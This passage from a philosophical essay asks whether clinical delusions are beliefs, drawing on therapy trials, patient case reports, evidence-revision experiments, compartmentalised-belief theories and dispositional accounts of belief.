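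Patients became readier to admit a mistake, which looks like better reasoning, but they did not become significantly more likely to come up with another explanation for their experiences. They also became less worried, although the therapy did not target worry, and this accounted for about as much of the improvement in paranoia as the greater readiness to admit a mistake did. Some patients may have become more open-minded because they were calmer.

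However, calming patients does not reliably weaken their delusions. *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* describes a German trial in which 47 patients had 25 sessions on managing their emotions and improving their view of themselves, while another 47 waited for treatment. The treated patients worried less, slept better and thought better of themselves, but their delusions did not improve significantly more than the waiting group's. The estimated effect on delusions was 0.45, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real.

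The newest meta-analysis of delusions, *Trauma-focused psychological interventions for psychosis* (Toutountzidis, Ricketts and Laws, 2026), combined 18 studies of a different kind of treatment, therapies that work on memories of traumatic events. Delusions eased by 0.55 standard deviations between the start and end of treatment. This before-and-after figure includes any improvement the patients would have made without therapy, so it cannot be compared with the effects from SlowMo or the Feeling Safe trial.

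### Patients who reasoned their way out

Trials report how much patients' conviction fell but seldom what the patients were thinking as it fell. We have to go back to single cases for that, and a few describe a patient giving up a delusion because it conflicted with something else.

In a 2007 account that Flores quotes, McKay and Cipolotti describe LU, a woman with Cotard delusion. They asked LU whether she had ever seen a dead person and how she had known the person was dead. She said she had seen her grandmother, whose eyes were closed and who did not move. LU then acknowledged that she was moving and talking, which did not fit her belief that she was dead, and she became less certain of it. Within a week of her first assessment, the delusion seemed to have gone.

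JK, faced with much the same conflict, had made herself an exception to the rule about the dead, whereas LU kept the rule and began to doubt the delusion. Both women saw an inconsistency and responded to it, but only LU did so in a way most people would consider reasonable.

Turner and Coltheart reported in 2010 on a patient recovering from Capgras delusion who went back over what could and could not have happened. The patient reasoned that Mary could not suddenly have disappeared from the room, so there had to be some other explanation. The patient also wondered how the woman who was there knew about things that had happened forty years earlier, and finally worked out that she had been Mary all along. People with Capgras delusion supposedly ignore this kind of indirect inconsistency, but this patient came to see that it mattered that an impostor would not know those things.

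Flores also quotes Robert Chapman, who wrote in 2002 about overcoming his delusions of grandeur and persecution. In effect, he gave himself cognitive therapy by looking for the strongest arguments against his own ideas, listing other explanations, and asking whether he had really seen a thing or only a "sign" of it.

These accounts are less conclusive than they seem. Delusions often fade without anyone arguing against them, and LU's might have been about to fade when McKay and Cipolotti asked about her grandmother. People who recover may also remember the process as more reasoned than it was. A man who woke up one morning no longer afraid of his enemies could easily review the evidence afterwards and credit it with his recovery. Still, LU's doubts began during the conversation, and the question about her grandmother almost certainly contributed to them.

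### The bias against disconfirming evidence

Therapy is a poor place to study how people respond to evidence, because so much else happens there. Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and their colleagues developed a simpler task that has nothing to do with the participants' delusions. Participants read about a situation a little at a time and rate how plausible several explanations are at each stage. One explanation looks likely at first but turns out to be wrong, another looks unlikely at first but turns out to be right, and at least one is absurd throughout.

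An item might begin with a man running down a street. He could be fleeing from someone, late for a train, running a race or, absurdly, trying to make the street longer. The next sentence adds that he keeps glancing over his shoulder, which fits the idea that he is fleeing. The last adds that he has a number pinned to his shirt, and most people then decide that he is in a race instead. The researchers look at how far each participant lowers the rating of the explanation that had looked good.

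When people with schizophrenia see evidence against an interpretation they had rated as plausible, they lower their rating much less than other people do. Moritz and Woodward call this a bias against disconfirming evidence and suspect that it helps sustain delusions. They inferred that such patients are "less able to revise false convictions in general".

Flores thinks the results do not show that patients are unable to respond to contrary evidence. Patients lower their ratings, but not by enough. They raise them as well as anyone when new information supports an explanation, and in some other tasks they respond too strongly to contrary evidence. The bias also appears in people with some schizophrenia-like traits, most of whom have no delusions. If the bias meant that a person could not respond to contrary evidence, many healthy people would be unable to revise any of their firm opinions.

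She explains the bias with another finding by the same researchers, which is that people with schizophrenia accept as plausible many explanations that others would dismiss. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. When someone learns something new, Bayes' theorem gives the odds he should now assign to an idea:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the new fact if the idea is true ÷ probability of the new fact if it is false)

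Suppose the man who fears his neighbours is 87 per cent sure they are plotting. If he thinks an uneventful walk to the shop is seven times as likely with harmless neighbours as with plotting ones, the walk should bring him down to about 49 per cent. But suppose he also finds it quite plausible that plotters would wait for a better moment. He may then think an uneventful walk is only twice as likely if they are harmless, and he should still be about 77 per cent sure. He follows the theorem in both cases, but he revises less in the second because he believes an excuse that most people would find implausible.

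Flores suggests that people with the bias might be responding rationally, given the explanations that seem possible to them. Their fault would then be in what they find plausible. This is almost the opposite of indifference to inconsistency, since a person who readily accepts far-fetched explanations can always make his beliefs fit together, as JK did.

She thinks that people with the bias find so many excuses partly because they are motivated to keep the threatened belief. That is plausible for a delusion that explains to a frightened person what is happening to him, but less plausible for a guess about why a stranger is running, which nobody has much reason to defend. A general bias also doesn't explain why a monothematic delusion concerns only one subject.

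### Capacities and the factors that mask them

The bias is one part of Flores's argument that patients keep the capacity to respond to evidence about their delusions. On her definition, a person has the capacity to respond to a piece of evidence if they *would* respond to it in a reasonable way under suitable internal conditions, though those conditions may hardly ever occur. Similarly, someone who can run ten kilometres in under forty minutes may do so only when rested, healthy and trying hard.

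Flores sets a fairly strict test by counting only facts as evidence. If experiences also counted, her claim would be too easy to establish, because most theorists already agree that delusions respond to experience. For example, a man may conclude that his wife is an impostor because her face no longer feels familiar. Flores wants to show that he could also respond to the fact that she remembers their wedding.

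Her argument from therapy has four steps:

1. When CBT succeeds, the patient responds reasonably to evidence against his delusion.
2. So at that moment he has the capacity to do so.
3. He is unlikely to have acquired the capacity in a small number of sessions, since that would require deep changes in how his mind works.
4. So he had it before the therapy, and something masked it.

Flores identifies three kinds of masking factor. The first is strange experience, which competes with what people tell the patient. HS, a man recovering from a failure to recognise that a stroke had paralysed his left side, said he still felt that he should be able to get up and walk. Asked whether he believed that he could, he said that he believed "just the exact opposite" and had to keep telling himself so. The effort needed to resist such a feeling may help explain why some patients give up a delusion for a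 while and then return to it.

The second factor is motivation. A delusion can be flattering, and even a frightening one may explain an experience that would otherwise make no sense. Giving it up also means admitting that something has gone badly wrong with one's mind. Chapman wrote that he had been afraid to check his ideas against reality in case they did not survive. Flores takes this avoidance as a sign that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence, since nobody needs to avoid evidence that could not change their mind. Andy Egan suggested to her that patients might instead avoid evidence because they do not want to discover that it doesn't change their minds. She finds this less likely, because it requires patients to have opinions about how well they respond to evidence, and because people like Chapman do not describe their fears this way.

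The third factor is reasoning biases. People with delusions tend to jump to conclusions from little information and to accept explanations too readily. Flores cites metacognitive training, which teaches patients to notice these habits and work around them, as evidence that patients can overcome the biases with effort.

On this account, different treatments remove different masks. Drugs that act on the dopamine system reduce the strange experiences. A trusting relationship with a therapist makes the patient less defensive, and training counteracts the biases. The Feeling Safe Programme, which helps with sleep and worry before the test in the street, resembles an application of her theory.

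The third step in her argument is the weak one. A man who is very drunk may be unable to follow a proof tonight, even though he only needs to sober up to follow it tomorrow. In the same way, better sleep and less worry might restore a patient's capacity to assess his delusion rather than uncover one he had throughout. The trials cannot settle which account is right, because both predict that he will improve once his insomnia is treated.

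Flores makes a similar argument about patients who recover without therapy. Once a delusion has gone, they clearly can assess the evidence about it, and she thinks it unlikely that they lost this capacity and then regained it. But people lose and regain capacities in many illnesses. A patient with a high fever may be unable to do simple sums, then do them easily a week later.

Whether an ability is masked or missing probably depends on the factor involved. Motives are good candidates for masks. Helton holds that the woman who cannot accept that her friend is a thief still has the relevant skills, but her affection keeps her from using them. Strange experiences could also act as masks, by giving the patient something to resist. Reasoning biases are harder to describe as masks. If a man finds far-fetched excuses plausible, the bias is part of how he judges plausibility, and there is no sounder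 judgement that it prevents him from using. Training may help him compensate for the bias, but that would not show that he had the ability all along, just as learning to use a ruler does not show that a person could always judge lengths well by eye.

### From successful therapy to belief

Defenders of the doxastic view have argued more directly from CBT that delusions are beliefs. Bayne and Pacherie argued that a theory of delusions should agree with the best clinical practice, in which the therapist treats the patient as believing his delusion. But a treatment can work for reasons other than those its practitioners have in mind, and several features of the trials make it uncertain whether CBT shows that patients believe their delusions.

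Freeman's and Garety's teams both recruited people with fears of persecution, nearly all of them with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and excluded anyone whose condition had a physical cause such as brain damage. But philosophers' doubts mostly concern Capgras and Cotard delusion, and there are only isolated reports on patients with those delusions, such as the ones about LU and the person who worked out that it was Mary.

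Another difficulty is that only some patients improve. Half of those who had the Feeling Safe therapy were still at least 50 per cent sure of their delusions when it ended. Flores would say that the therapy did not remove all of their masking factors. This may be true, but if she treats every success as evidence of a capacity and explains every failure by a masking factor, no result could count against her. To avoid this, she needs evidence of a masking factor that does not depend on the patient's failure to improve, such as a measured lack of response to familiar faces. Flores allows that there may be a few delusions that no evidence could change, and she thinks defenders of the doxastic view need not count those as beliefs.

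The patients who did improve may not have been responding to evidence. In the Feeling Safe trial, conviction fell by 27 points among those who had only befriending, compared with 38 points among those who had the therapy. Perhaps simple kindness did most of the work, or perhaps many of the patients would have improved anyway. Conviction is also lower at times of day when people with schizophrenia are in company. Flores suggests that the company may supply evidence against the delusion, but it might just be soothing. (Befriending could supply evidence too. Someone who expects harm from other people and spends sixteen pleasant sessions with a stranger has learned something relevant, even if neither of them mentions the delusion.)

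Few patients in the trial argued themselves out of their fears. Only one of the 64 completed the module on reasoning, while 56 completed the one that involved going into feared situations. Freeman and colleagues found that patients' greater readiness to admit a possible mistake could statistically account for 94 per cent of the therapy's effect on conviction. But "How sure are you?" and "Could you be mistaken?" are nearly the same question, so we would expect the answers to change together, and the finding doesn't show what changed them.

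Therapists can also weaken delusions by working on something other than the delusions, such as traumatic memories. Technology Networks' *Trauma-Focused CBT Improves Recovery in People With Psychosis and PTSD* describes a trial in which 305 people with both psychosis and post-traumatic stress received either usual care or a nine-month therapy that dealt directly with their traumatic memories. Those who had the therapy became less paranoid and less troubled by the memories. The therapy also included CBT for psychosis, so we can't tell how much each part contributed to the improvement.

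In the Feeling Safe trial, 96 per cent of patients were taking antipsychotic drugs. Because this was true of both groups, medication probably does not explain why one did better than the other, but it could also explain some of the improvement they shared. Some physical treatments offer the patient no evidence at all. NYU Langone's *Gentle Brain Ultrasound May Help Ease Delusions in Schizophrenia* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten patients each had one real and one sham session of ultrasound aimed at a structure deep in the brain. Their scores for delusions fell by an average of 1.2 points after the real session and rose by 0.4 after the sham one. The result is preliminary because the study was so small, but if it holds up, ten minutes of ultrasound can make a person less deluded without giving him any new evidence about his supposed enemies.

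This shows that a fall in conviction is not enough to establish that a state responds to evidence, because the change has to depend on what the evidence was. It does not show that delusions are not beliefs, since a blow to the head can also remove a belief. A good trial would give every patient the same therapist, number of sessions and amount of kindness, and vary only whether the facts they discussed were relevant to the delusion. A comparison with befriending comes closest to this, and the Feeling Safe therapy's 11-point advantage over befriending is the best estimate so far of what the more specific techniques contribute.

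Even if evidence does make the difference, the state a patient gives up at the end of therapy may not be the one he had at the beginning. A man with a vague and dreadful idea about his neighbours may never have asked himself whether it was true. When a therapist asks him to rate how sure he is of it, list his reasons and predict what will happen at the shop, she may lead him to form an opinion for the first time. He would then revise a real belief, but one that the therapy had helped to create. HS's case suggests another possibility: the original state survives and the patient learns to overrule it. HS kept the feeling that he could walk and added the firm belief that he could not. If other patients recover in this way, therapy gives them a new belief without revising the old state.

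The results are also compatible with Currie's metacognitive account, on which the patient imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife and mistakes this imagining for a belief. His mistake is itself a belief, and he can correct it. As the therapist goes through the evidence with him, the patient considers whether the woman is an impostor, concludes that she is not, and so discovers that he does not believe what he thought he believed. He would report a fall in conviction, just as a believer would. SlowMo includes practice in noticing one's thoughts and standing back from them, which is roughly what Currie's patient needs.

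The two accounts might still predict different patterns of recovery. If a patient believes his delusion, evidence should be able to lower his confidence gradually, from 90 per cent to 70 and then to 40. If he has believed all along that the woman is his wife and only misjudged his own state of mind, the change should be more sudden, when he realises the mistake. LU passed through a period of uncertainty, which fits the first pattern better. One case cannot decide the matter, and people sometimes give up real beliefs all at once. But the Feeling Safe therapists recorded their patients' conviction at every session, so researchers could check which pattern is more common, at least for fears of persecution. To test Currie's account where it is most plausible, they would need the same records from people with Capgras delusion.

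## Compartmentalised belief

A therapist gets a patient to consider his delusion together with the beliefs that conflict with it, which he may seldom do in the rest of his life. Some philosophers think that ordinary minds are divided in much the same way. On their view, a person has several bodies of belief, called fragments or compartments. Each is roughly consistent and guides what the person says and does in some circumstances but not in others. A belief in one can conflict with a belief in another for years before the person notices. If a delusion is a belief in a compartment of its own, a patient could believe it without resolving its conflicts with much else that he thinks.

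### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed three things about Princeton:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. Even with that much leeway, the three beliefs cannot all be true. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east–west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north–south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, which is too large for them to be roughly parallel.

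Because his beliefs were inconsistent, Lewis might seem to have been committed to believing everything, like Ada with her mistake about Fermat's Last Theorem. He denied this because he had never used the three beliefs together. His beliefs were in two overlapping compartments, and only the belief that the street and railway were parallel was in both. Leaving out the word "roughly", they looked like this:

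| Compartment | What it contained | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | The street runs east–west; the two are parallel | The railway runs east–west |
| Second | The railway runs north–south; the two are parallel | The street runs north–south |

Each compartment describes a possible town. Lewis counted something as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one compartment. By this rule he believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because no single compartment contained all three. Drawing a conclusion from all three would have required premises from both compartments, which he never combined. Someone who believes A and believes B can normally infer "A and B", but on this view the inference is safe only when both beliefs come from the same compartment.

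When Lewis finally put the beliefs together, he immediately gave up the first two and kept the third, concluding that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

Lewis was also inclined to think that a compartment contains everything that follows from the beliefs in it, though he admitted that this would take "some strenuous defending". If he was right, his beliefs conflicted more sharply than his list suggests, because one compartment contained the belief that the street ran east–west and the other contained the belief that it did not. So a person could have directly inconsistent beliefs about a street he often used and not notice.

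### Why one inconsistent set is not enough

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that the simpler view that Lewis had a single, inconsistent set of beliefs would not explain how such a person behaves. He imagines Lewis on Nassau Street, pointing at right angles to the street when someone asks which way is north. On the train, Lewis points along the track instead. Someone who thought that the town was geometrically impossible might choose directions at random or start reading about strange geometries, but Lewis does neither. He behaves in two different ways, each of which would make sense in a possible town. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's suggestion that beliefs are less like a map than an atlas, from which a person selects the map he needs.

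Compartments can also explain lapses that involve no inconsistency. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a power cut turned off the television, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend's embarrassment when the computer would not start suggests that the friend had known all along that it needed electricity, but had not used this knowledge in deciding what to do.

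We cannot always tell compartments apart by time or place. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker about a chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice. One body of belief guides his moves while another guides his advice. An account of delusions would need to allow for this too, because the man with dementia in Noordhof's example spoke gently to his wife even while he maintained that she was an impostor.

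### Davidson's partitions and delusions

Lewis had no reason to keep his beliefs about the street and the railway apart. Donald Davidson used a similar idea to explain self-deception, in which a person does have a reason. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, recounts Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. Carlos believes that he will fail because he has already failed twice and his instructor keeps discouraging him. The thought is painful, and the pain leads him to believe that he will pass. Davidson supposed that a boundary in Carlos's mind keeps the two beliefs apart. He did not expect Carlos to find this boundary by looking inward, since it was only a way for others to make sense of him. The boundary would disappear if Carlos became aware of both beliefs together.

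In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan described compartmentalised systems of belief as the normal human condition. Martin Davies and Egan later considered what compartments might contribute to an account of delusion. (Egan has also proposed that delusions are a hybrid of belief and imagining, which is a separate idea.)

In Capgras delusion, a husband might believe in one compartment that the woman in the house is an impostor, and in another that she is his wife. The first body of belief guides what he tells his doctor, and the second guides how he treats her at breakfast. This account avoids a problem with Currie's metacognitive account, which does not explain why a husband who thinks he holds two contradictory beliefs is not bothered. If his beliefs are compartmentalised, he may never consider the two together, so he has no reason to be bothered.

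However, Davidson's explanation of why the beliefs separate does not transfer easily to the Capgras delusion. Carlos finds it comforting to think that he will pass, but few people would find it comforting to think that a stranger had replaced their wife. Perhaps a strange experience activates the delusion instead. Bayne suggests calling the delusion of DS, who recognised his parents on the telephone but not by sight, "stimulus bound". He doubts that this could explain delusions that have no particular stimulus. Many Capgras patients also describe the supposed impostor to a psychiatrist when that person is not in the room.

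Compartments create a difficulty for the repaired version of Currie and Ravenscroft's argument, which counts a state as a belief only if the person has some tendency to keep it consistent with his other beliefs. While Lewis kept his two maps apart, his beliefs about the railway did not affect his beliefs about the street, yet both were plainly beliefs. He had the required tendency, but it had no effect until he considered them together. So a patient who leaves his delusion in conflict with his other beliefs may have the same tendency. To find out, we need to know what he does when he thinks about them together.

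### An experiment on bringing conflicting beliefs together

Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, studied what healthy people do in that situation. In the first of two experiments, 500 adults in the United States each answered three related questions online. One of the four sets of questions was about whales:

1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

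Half the design used this order, so people answered the first question before anything reminded them of the rule about mammals. The other half reversed it, so people had just considered the rule when they reached the question about whales. Participants could always answer "I don't know", which reduced guessing, and Sommer and Lombrozo did not count any set containing that answer as inconsistent. Afterwards they showed each participant all three questions and answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any answers.

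When the useful information came last, 20.5 per cent of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8 per cent when it came first. The odds of revising answers were about seven times as high for people who had been inconsistent as for other participants. Of the 83 people who revised something, 70 per cent changed an answer that was causing an inconsistency.

But a person can change an answer without changing a belief, because he may understand the question differently the second time. The second experiment, with 274 people, therefore included questions designed to cause this shift. In one set, participants said whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who says all ducks lay eggs is probably thinking of kinds of duck. The question about males then makes him interpret "all ducks" more strictly, though he has learned nothing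 about ducks.

Each participant answered one set like the whale questions and one like the duck questions, with the helpful information last. They then said why they had changed or kept their answers. They could blame the answers themselves or how they had interpreted the questions.

| | Sets like the whale questions | Sets like the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
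| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their interpretation | 56% | 87% |
| Of these, gave another reason | 2% | 5% |

The difference between 42 and 8 per cent suggests that the whale questions often revealed a real conflict between beliefs. But more than half of those who gave inconsistent answers to such questions blamed how they had interpreted them. Some may have been saving face, while others had probably understood the question differently. Sommer and Lombrozo's most cautious estimate includes only the 8 per cent of participants, about 22 people, who gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them, and said that their own answers had been wrong. Even this small group is enough to show that people sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs and want to correct them on seeing them together.

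Asking participants whether they wanted to revise their answers may have made them suspect a mistake, but those with consistent answers were asked too and revised less often. Participants also had little at stake in whether whales have hair, so they probably did not need a strong motive to prefer consistency.

Participants who kept their inconsistent answers often denied that there was a real contradiction. They were more likely than those who revised to say that every answer was correct on some interpretation. Participants could also say that their answers were inconsistent but that they were unsure what to do about it. The list did not include the option that would matter most for Currie and Ravenscroft's argument, that the answers were inconsistent and the participant did not mind. Anyone who felt that way would have had to write it in under "Other".

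### When a patient sees the contradiction

Compartments could explain why the woman in Tumulty's example said that her husband was dead and also that he was a patient in her hospital. She may never have considered the two claims together. But suppose a doctor asks her how both can be true, and she agrees that they cannot, yet keeps asserting both without concern. The doctor's question should bring the two beliefs together. In that situation, Lewis corrected his mistake and Carlos's boundary was supposed to disappear.

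A defender of compartments could reply that the woman may have understood the doctor's question without considering both beliefs together. Similarly, Egan's friend could probably have explained that computers need electricity while walking upstairs to use one. Something similar may be true of some patients in Buchanan's study who ignored a possible contradiction to their delusions.

The reply is less convincing if the patient states both claims in answer to consecutive questions. The defender would have to say that a different compartment guided each answer, although the patient was in the same room, talking to the same doctor about the same subject. Egan warns against dividing compartments this finely, taking up a worry raised by Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. They point out that such a theory can become a mere list of what a person tends to do in very specific situations. It would then fit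 any behaviour without explaining it.

Something else must therefore explain why the patient remains unmoved, and compartments do not help us choose among the possible explanations. She may be strongly motivated to keep the beliefs apart even when someone points out the conflict. She may have lost the ability to revise them, in which case her delusion could be the sort of malfunctioning belief that Miyazono and Bortolotti describe. Or, as Currie proposed, she may be imagining one of the two things rather than believing it.

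Noticing a conflict does not always lead healthy people to resolve it either. Johnston discusses Berislav Marušić's example of a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit. His record suggests he will smoke again, but he can hardly plan to stop unless he thinks he will succeed. Johnston argues that the smoker can rationally hold both beliefs and use both in his reasoning, for example when deciding whether to give away his cigarettes. One could object that he is simply unsure whether he will succeed. But even if Johnston is right, the smoker is not indifferent to the conflict. He has reasons on both sides and has to find a way to act on them, whereas the patient sees no need to do anything.

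### Confining a belief to a context

Bayne objects that belief, unlike imagining, "cannot be compartmentalized", because all of a person's beliefs are about one world. He also contrasts belief with assumption, which a person can commit to for a particular context. An accountant may assume 3 per cent inflation in one forecast and 5 per cent in another without contradicting herself.

Bayne is describing what the norms of belief permit, and a person with a divided mind can break those norms, so Lewis's case does not refute him. Lewis made a mistake in believing that the street ran one way when he was walking and another way when he was on the train, so, unlike the accountant, he had something to correct. Bayne's objection is therefore compatible with the view that a patient believes his delusion in one compartment and something contrary in another, though it implies that the patient breaks the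 norms of belief in doing so.

Bayne was responding to a 2010 paper in which Marga Reimer compared patients with philosophical sceptics, such as one who still says she knows where her car keys are. Reimer argues that if patients' failure to act on their delusions means that they do not believe them, then such philosophers do not believe their doctrines either. She finds it more plausible that the sceptic believes her doctrine while thinking about the arguments for it and stops believing it when she makes her morning coffee. A patient might likewise have his delusion only while attending to whatever seems to support it.

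Bayne points out that this does not fit well with another of Reimer's suggestions, that both the sceptic and the patient compartmentalise their beliefs. If the sceptic stops believing her doctrine whenever she returns to everyday life, she has no sceptical belief left to keep in a separate compartment. He suggests that Reimer could instead say that the sceptic always has both beliefs but only one is active at a time. This would be close to Lewis's account of his own beliefs.

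Bayne also doubts that the sceptic changes her mind about scepticism when she looks for her keys. If interrupted, she might explain, without being reminded of the sceptical arguments, that she knows where her keys are in an ordinary sense but not in the more demanding sense that interests philosophers. She speaks differently at home because it is hard to hold an everyday conversation without claiming to know anything. So she recognises a tension and has something to say about it, whereas Bayne thinks that patients with delusions seem to recognise none. He thinks that a patient who starts to be troubled by the tension may be recovering.

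The case reports do not support such a sharp contrast. JK and Esmé Weijun Wang both saw that a beating heart was a problem for the idea that they were dead. Bayne could say that both women were beginning to recover, but he would need evidence besides their noticing the conflict. The comparison with the sceptic works fairly well for JK, who made an exception of herself, because she and the sceptic both try to reconcile what they say. It is less helpful for a patient who makes no such attempt.

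### Norby's case against compartments

Norby (2014) argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of compartments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Whether a person retrieves a memory depends on things like how recently he used it and whether something prompts him. Someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it when he sees the letters "Sal". Two memories can respond to different prompts even if the same memory system stores both, so the proposed compartments need not match any division that psychologists have found.

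Perhaps compartments are only a useful way to model beliefs. On this model, a belief guides a person's behaviour when its compartment is active. But Norby thinks that calling a compartment active just means that the beliefs in it are guiding behaviour. If so, the model amounts only to the claim that a belief guides behaviour when it guides behaviour.

Sommer and Lombrozo have a related doubt. If people sort beliefs by topic, the beliefs involved in the whale questions should all be in the same compartment, yet people still gave inconsistent answers. If each statement could have its own compartment, the idea would explain nothing. Sommer and Lombrozo think inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, describes this problem as a dilemma in which compartments are "either explanatorily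 lightweight or empirically refuted", though he defends a model that includes them.

Johnston is not sure that Norby's objection is fatal, since research on memory might help to predict when each compartment becomes active. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, offer an account that does make predictions. They propose that the mind stores information in separate structures that a person can access independently. If two contradictory beliefs are in the same structure, the conflict triggers revision, but this need not happen if they are in different ones. Irrelevant changes of context should also affect which belief a person uses.

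Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food. Experimenters then ring the bell without food in a second room until the dog stops salivating. When they return the dog to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. The same happens with people, and researchers have observed the effect even after 160 trials intended to remove the association. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that the training in the second room left the information stored for the first room unchanged. Their explanation does more than redescribe the behaviour, because researchers can specify the two rooms before they know how the dog will behave.

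It is less clear that the results apply to beliefs, since an association between a bell and food may not be a belief, a question Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open. Norby could also say that the rooms act as prompts and that there is only one store of information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two stores with only one accessible at a time and having one store with only half accessible. If delusions work similarly, a patient who gives up a delusion at the clinic might regain it at home, where he first acquired it. Therapists could test this by recording how convinced he is in each place.

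Norby's remaining objection matters most for delusions. If acting as though something were true in *some* circumstances were enough for believing it, states that are not beliefs would count as beliefs. In an example Norby adapts from Stalnaker, someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. His listener knows that the tooth is not gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. She acts for a while as though the tooth were gold without believing it. The children who pretend to be elephants also act as though something were true without believing it. So the fact that a delusion guides what a patient tells his doctor is not enough to show that he believes it.

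A defender of compartments can answer that a compartmentalised belief differs from an imagining, or from something accepted for the sake of conversation, in what happens when a person considers both claims together. The listener knew all along that the tooth was not gold, and she felt no pressure to change her mind. Lewis had to change his beliefs when he compared his two maps. But a patient who considers his delusion and a contrary belief together, and feels no pressure to change either, responds as the listener did. To maintain that he believes both, the defender would need evidence that something is blocking the pressure he would otherwise feel.

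## Partial belief, in-between states and other attitudes

A patient who feels no pressure to choose between two conflicting claims may not fully believe either of them. He might be unsure of both, or his state of mind might resemble belief in some ways but not in others. People use "partial belief" for both, and Bayne warns against confusing them. A woman who is 60 per cent sure that it will rain has an ordinary opinion, held with moderate confidence. A man who insists that he is a dog but never barks may have no doubts at all, but his conviction has oddly little effect.

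### Low confidence

Suppose a husband has a credence of 0.7 that the woman in his house is an impostor and a credence of 0.3 that she is not. These credences are consistent because they add up to 1, so he has no contradiction to resolve. If he had a credence of 0.9 in each claim, his credences would be inconsistent because they would add up to 1.8.

Betting shows what would be wrong with that. Imagine one ticket that pays £1 if she is an impostor and another that pays £1 if she is not. He buys both, at prices that match his credences:

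| Credence that she is an impostor | Credence that she is not | Cost of both tickets | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | £1.00 | £1.00 | Breaks even |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | £1.80 | £1.00 | Loses 80p |

Exactly one ticket will pay, so in the second case he loses money whoever the woman is.

Low confidence can remove larger conflicts too. A woman with Cotard delusion might be 0.6 sure that she is dead, 0.5 sure that the dead cannot talk and 0.9 sure that she is talking. The three claims cannot all be true, but her credences are just low enough to be consistent. Low confidence would also explain some mixed behaviour. A man who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his daughter has poisoned his dinner would sensibly refuse to eat it, but he might not report her to the police.

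If patients have credences like these, Currie and Ravenscroft's argument fails because the patients have no inconsistency to be indifferent to. Some patients seem to be this unsure. In the SlowMo trial, patients initially put the chance that they were mistaken at 35 per cent on average.

But many patients report no doubt. If a man is certain that his wife has been replaced, his credence that this woman is his wife should be zero, and low confidence cannot explain why he also treats her as his wife. If he instead overstates his certainty, he is wrong about his own state of mind, as he is on Currie's metacognitive account, and we would again need to explain how he came to make that mistake.

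Schwitzgebel has a different objection, which Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, applies to delusions. Some people confidently say in one sort of situation that God exists and confidently deny it in another. Calling them 70 per cent sure would be misleading, because they don't hesitate in either situation. Gradually forgetting somebody's surname is also different from slowly losing confidence in a claim.

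A doctor could check whether low confidence explains the case by asking a patient to divide 100 points between "She is my wife" and "She is not my wife". A patient who was merely unsure should be able to do this and see why giving more points to one claim leaves fewer for the other. A patient who wanted to give 90 points to each and saw nothing wrong with that would still have the problem that the appeal to credence was meant to remove. On Bayne's view, he would also be breaking a norm, because the norms of belief apply to credences too, in proportion to the person's confidence.

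### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, so a person can partly believe it without being unsure. He calls the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with a belief its stereotype. Someone who fits the stereotype for believing that it is raining tends to take an umbrella when she goes out, avoid planning a picnic, and be pleased and surprised to hear that the rain has stopped. A person can match the stereotype closely, loosely or hardly at all.

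*Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine, who secretly sniffs her son's clothes for marijuana but feels smug when a neighbour tearfully describes his own child's drug problem. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes her son smokes marijuana or that she doesn't, and calls this an in-between case. He compares "believes" to a vague word like "tall". If someone asks whether a man is tall, the most helpful answer may be that he is five foot eleven. On his view, once we have described what Geraldine tends to do, think and feel, there is no further fact about whether she really believes it.

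On this account, whether it is reasonable to say that someone believes something can depend on who is listening. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but has only a confused idea of who the Pilgrims were. We could tell her teacher that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, because the teacher wants to know how she will do on the test. The same description might mislead a psychologist studying children's views about racial justice.

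Bayne and Pacherie used this account in 2005 to defend the doxastic view against Currie. They argued that fear, strange experiences and loss of motivation can excuse a patient for not behaving like a typical believer. If he has no such excuse, whether we should say he believes the delusion depends on the context and on our interests in describing him.

Tumulty objects that some of these factors may have removed the patient's dispositions altogether. She also thinks the appeal to our interests gives the doxastic view very little support. If "he believes it" is only a convenient summary of a patient's dispositions, it cannot show that Currie is wrong to call the patient's state an imagining. Porcher adds that, for some patients and some audiences, "he imagines it" might be the more convenient summary.

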